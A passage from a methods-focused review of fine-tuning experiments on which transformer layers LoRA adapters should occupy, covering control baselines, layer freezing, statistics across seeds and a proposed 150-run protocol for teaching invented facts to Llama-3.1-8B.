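| *Beyond Static Snapshots* | Scheduling accuracy (%) | 39.8 | 40.7 | – |
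| *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* | Perplexity (lower is better) | 12.32 | 16.42 | 5.75 |

Choosing layers made no detectable difference in the scheduling task but a clear one with the Chinese instructions, where adapting the first 12 layers (14.06) or the last 12 (15.00) also did worse than adapting the chosen ones. Adapting all the layers was much better still. That study's methods all gave 5.75 when they covered every layer, as they should, since they were then training the same layers. Checking that these scores match is an easy way to catch a mistake in the code.

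The retention result for Llama-3.2-1B needs more caution because the models with random layers or all layers adapted scored slightly below chance on the three common-sense tests. Guessing would average about 28%, since two tests have four options per question and the other has three. These models may have stopped answering in the expected form, so their scores don't measure how much knowledge they had lost.

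A single random set is also a weak baseline because some random sets are much better than others. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* drew ten random sets for each number of layers. If placement made no difference, a window chosen in advance would beat all ten about once in 11 tries. With 19 random sets, this would happen once in 20.

Random layers are also usually spread over the whole model, whereas a window's layers are adjacent. Xu and colleagues recommend spreading adapters out when only some layers can have them, because the changes then interfere less with one another. If a random set beats a late window, the reason could be that it includes early layers or that its layers are far apart. The moving window isolates depth better, since it covers eight adjacent layers at every position.

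### Training the opposite set of layers

When adapters in a few layers beat adapters in every layer, the reason could be that they have fewer parameters. Researchers can test this by freezing those few layers and training the rest, as Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) do in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, in an experiment on whether models can describe preferences they have learned.

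Researchers gave 100 fictional characters hidden preferences. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. They trained models to choose between pairs of options as each character would, without telling the models the preferences. They then asked the models to rate how much each attribute mattered, in a separate conversation. A report was faithful if these ratings matched the preferences revealed by the model's own choices.

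Qwen3-14B made good choices with rank-8 adapters in all 40 layers, but described them badly. It still chose well with adapters in only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, and its descriptions became much more faithful.

Atkinson and colleagues then did the reverse, freezing the lower layers and training the ones above. Faithfulness was about zero when they trained the last 5, 10, 15 or 20 layers, and negative when they trained the last 25, 30 or 35, meaning the reports tended to contradict the choices. So training fewer parameters was not enough to produce the improvement. The cleanest comparison is between the first 20 layers and the last 20, because both have the same number of adapters of the same size.

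Atkinson and colleagues used a different kind of test, and their results support the importance of early layers. They trained adapters throughout the larger Qwen3-32B, then switched them off layer by layer at two points in training. Late in training, when the model's reports had become faithful, its behaviour depended on adapters five or six layers lower than at the earlier point, when the reports were unfaithful.

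The layer-freezing experiments used one seed and one learning rate for all sites, so they don't meet the other standards described here. They also tested self-reports, so their results don't show which site is best for facts. But the same design would be useful for the Norvessa facts. The researchers could compare training layers 25–32 with training layers 1–24, using rank 24 in the top eight layers and rank 8 in the other 24 to match the total number of adapter parameters. If training the lower 24 layers worked just as well, the late layers would be a convenient place to put the facts but not a necessary one.

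### Frozen layers still receive changed inputs

Freezing a layer fixes its weights but not its output, because adapters in earlier layers change its input. A model with adapters in layers 1–8 has as many frozen layers as one with adapters in layers 25–32, but much more of the original computation is unchanged in the second model.

Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, measured how much this matters. The experiment taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts by ordinary fine-tuning, with some weights frozen. Retention is the lowest of the model's scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science, where guessing would give about 0.25. These are averages over nine seeds:

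| Weights frozen | Retention | New facts learned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 0.577 | – |
| None | 0.263 | 0.988 |
| Attention | 0.356 | 0.990 |
| Attention and a random 35.2% of each MLP matrix | 0.426 | 0.994 |
| Attention and a selected 35.2% of each MLP matrix | 0.502 | 0.990 |

The selection method estimates how much a change to each weight would disturb the model's output:

score_ij = g_i² × average(x_j²)

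Here x_j is the input that the weight multiplies, and g_i measures how strongly the weight's output affects later computation. Aguilar froze the weights with the highest scores.

Freezing selected weights raised retention by 0.146 over freezing attention alone, but freezing random weights raised it by 0.070, so the selection itself added only 0.076. Without the random mask as a control, the selection method would have seemed almost twice as useful as it was. Every version learned nearly all the facts, so the better retention in some models wasn't a result of learning less.

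Aguilar also traced changes in the inputs of frozen MLP neurons in the same model. About 49% of the change came from attention and 27% from MLP neurons that were still training. The other 24% or so came from frozen neurons, whose own outputs had changed because their inputs had. In a small image network, cutting the connections from trainable neurons into frozen ones protected the old task much better. Those connections can't be cut in an ordinary transformer without changing how it works, because every layer reads the same residual stream.

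The learning rate in the main experiment was deliberately high enough to cause severe forgetting, and full fine-tuning left the model's accuracy close to chance. The gains would probably be smaller in training that caused less forgetting. Aguilar also masked individual weights throughout the model, so the results don't show which depths are safest.

Researchers who compare adapters at different layers should therefore measure how much each adapter changes the model overall. They can run unrelated text through the model before and after training and compare the vectors at every layer and the final probabilities. They should also check that the frozen weights are identical afterwards, as Aguilar did, since some training software can alter weights that were meant to stay fixed.

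Computers often store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that can round small updates away. Aguilar estimated that rounding would cancel typical updates to 35.2% of the MLP weights in Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The share ranged from 24% to 48% across the model's attention and MLP matrices, so some layers may unintentionally train less than others. The problem mainly affects large weights, and LoRA weights start small, so it matters most in studies that train the original weights.

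### Checking what the model has learned

The original model should be tested on every question before training, because questions it already answers correctly can't measure new learning. Aguilar invented 200 facts and trained on only 150 of them. If a model also improves on the other 50, it has learned to guess plausible answers or to follow the format. A model trained on the format without the tested facts can serve the same purpose, as in the grafting experiments on film casts.

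The training data should not contain the test wording. Aguilar trained on four statements of each fact and tested with a question. Researchers should also report each question format separately and test unrelated facts.

False statements need true ones to go with them. A model that always answers "no" would score 100% on questions like "Is Norvessa's capital Merin?" Adding the same number of questions like "Is Norvessa's capital Lumo?" makes it possible to calculate

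balanced accuracy = ½ × (true statements accepted + false statements rejected)

where both terms are shares between 0 and 1. A model that always says "no", or always says "yes", scores 50%.

A comparison can also count how often each model wrongly answers "does not apply". When Ramnauth and Scassellati raised the rank of their late adapters from 8 to 32, this error rose from 21.1% to 31.2% of the paraphrased questions about completed procedures, so increasing capacity can make the bias worse. The model with adapters in all layers never made the error on those questions, and no adapter produced it for causal rules.

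### Seeds and planned comparisons

Three training runs per site are too few for a reliable test. Ramnauth and Scassellati calculated p-values by resampling the differences between sites over three seeds. If all three differences are positive, every resampled average is positive too, and the method gives a p-value below 0.001 even if the differences are small and uneven. For this reason, they treat their p-values as descriptive only. A test that counts only the signs of the differences can't give a p-value below 1/8 with three seeds, but it can reach 1/32, or 0.031, with five.

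Five seeds still leave a lot of uncertainty. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors on each side of the average with five seeds, compared with 4.3 with three. Using the same seeds at every site and comparing the sites seed by seed removes some of the noise. Giving each seed a new set of invented facts would also show whether the result depends on the particular facts used.

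With many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. Five sites form ten pairs, and testing each pair on acquisition, transfer and boundedness with two parameter budgets makes 60 tests. If the sites didn't differ, about three of those tests would still fall below p = 0.05. Researchers should choose a few comparisons in advance and label the rest as exploratory.

Researchers who need many tests can use the Holm correction. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and requires the first to be below 0.05/m, the second below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. When Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth applied it to their 258 main tests, 117 of the 151 positive results remained significant.

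They also ran a test only if ordinary LoRA had improved on the original model by at least two points, to avoid comparing sites on a task that no adapter had learned. Such a rule would have helped the Norvessa study with its other models, because Gemma had barely learned to transfer causal rules with the number of examples chosen for Llama.

### A protocol with 150 runs

The following design would test most of these points in Llama-3.1-8B:

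| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Adapter site | Layers 1–8, 13–20 or 25–32; eight random layers; all 32 layers | 5 |
| Capacity | 5,242,880 or 20,971,520 trained parameters | 2 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁴, 3 × 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³, with α fixed | 3 |
| Seed | A different set of facts for each, shared by all sites | 5 |

This makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 150 runs. The small budget allows rank 8 in eight layers or rank 2 in all 32, and the large budget allows rank 32 in eight layers or rank 8 in all 32. The small-budget windows and the large-budget full stack both use rank 8, so they can be compared at equal rank per layer without extra runs.

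1. For each seed, invent 200 facts, check that the original model doesn't know them, and train on 150. Draw a new random set of eight layers for each seed.
2. Write down the main comparisons before training. Late against early adapters on transfer, and late adapters against random layers, would be reasonable choices.
3. Train every configuration for the same number of steps and save the model at regular intervals.
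4. Choose the learning rate for each seed from the other four seeds' validation scores, so that no run helps to choose its own rate. If the best rate is the lowest or highest, add another beyond it.
5. Compare the sites after equal steps and at two or three levels of training loss. Test direct recall, paraphrases, true and false statements, the 50 untrained facts and unrelated knowledge.
6. At the better budget, move the window through the four positions that the main design skips. With five seeds each, this adds 20 runs. Five more runs can train the 24 layers outside the best window.

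Five random sets give a reasonable average but can't show that a window is exceptional, so more sets would be needed if a window beat them only narrowly. The results would also apply to only one model. A second model would need its own search for the number of examples and the learning rate.

The possible results would support different conclusions:

| Result | What it would show | What it would not show |
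|---|---|---|
| Late adapters beat early ones after equal steps but not at equal loss | Late adapters learn faster | That early layers are unsuitable for facts |
| Late adapters transfer better at equal loss with both budgets | The site affects what the model learns from the same examples | That the model keeps its original facts in late layers |
| Late adapters do no better than random layers | Late layers have no clear advantage over an equally large, scattered set | That every site is equally good |
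| Late adapters beat random layers, but the other 24 layers learn equally well | Late layers are sufficient but not necessary | That both sets of layers learn in the same way |
| Late adapters beat random layers, and the other 24 layers learn badly | Late layers matter for this kind of training | That a better method couldn't use the lower layers |
| Full-stack adapters beat every window with both budgets | Small changes at many depths work better than larger ones in a single window | Which combination of layers is responsible |
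| Late adapters reject more false statements but also more true ones | Late adapters make the model more inclined to say "no" | That the model has learned when the fact applies |
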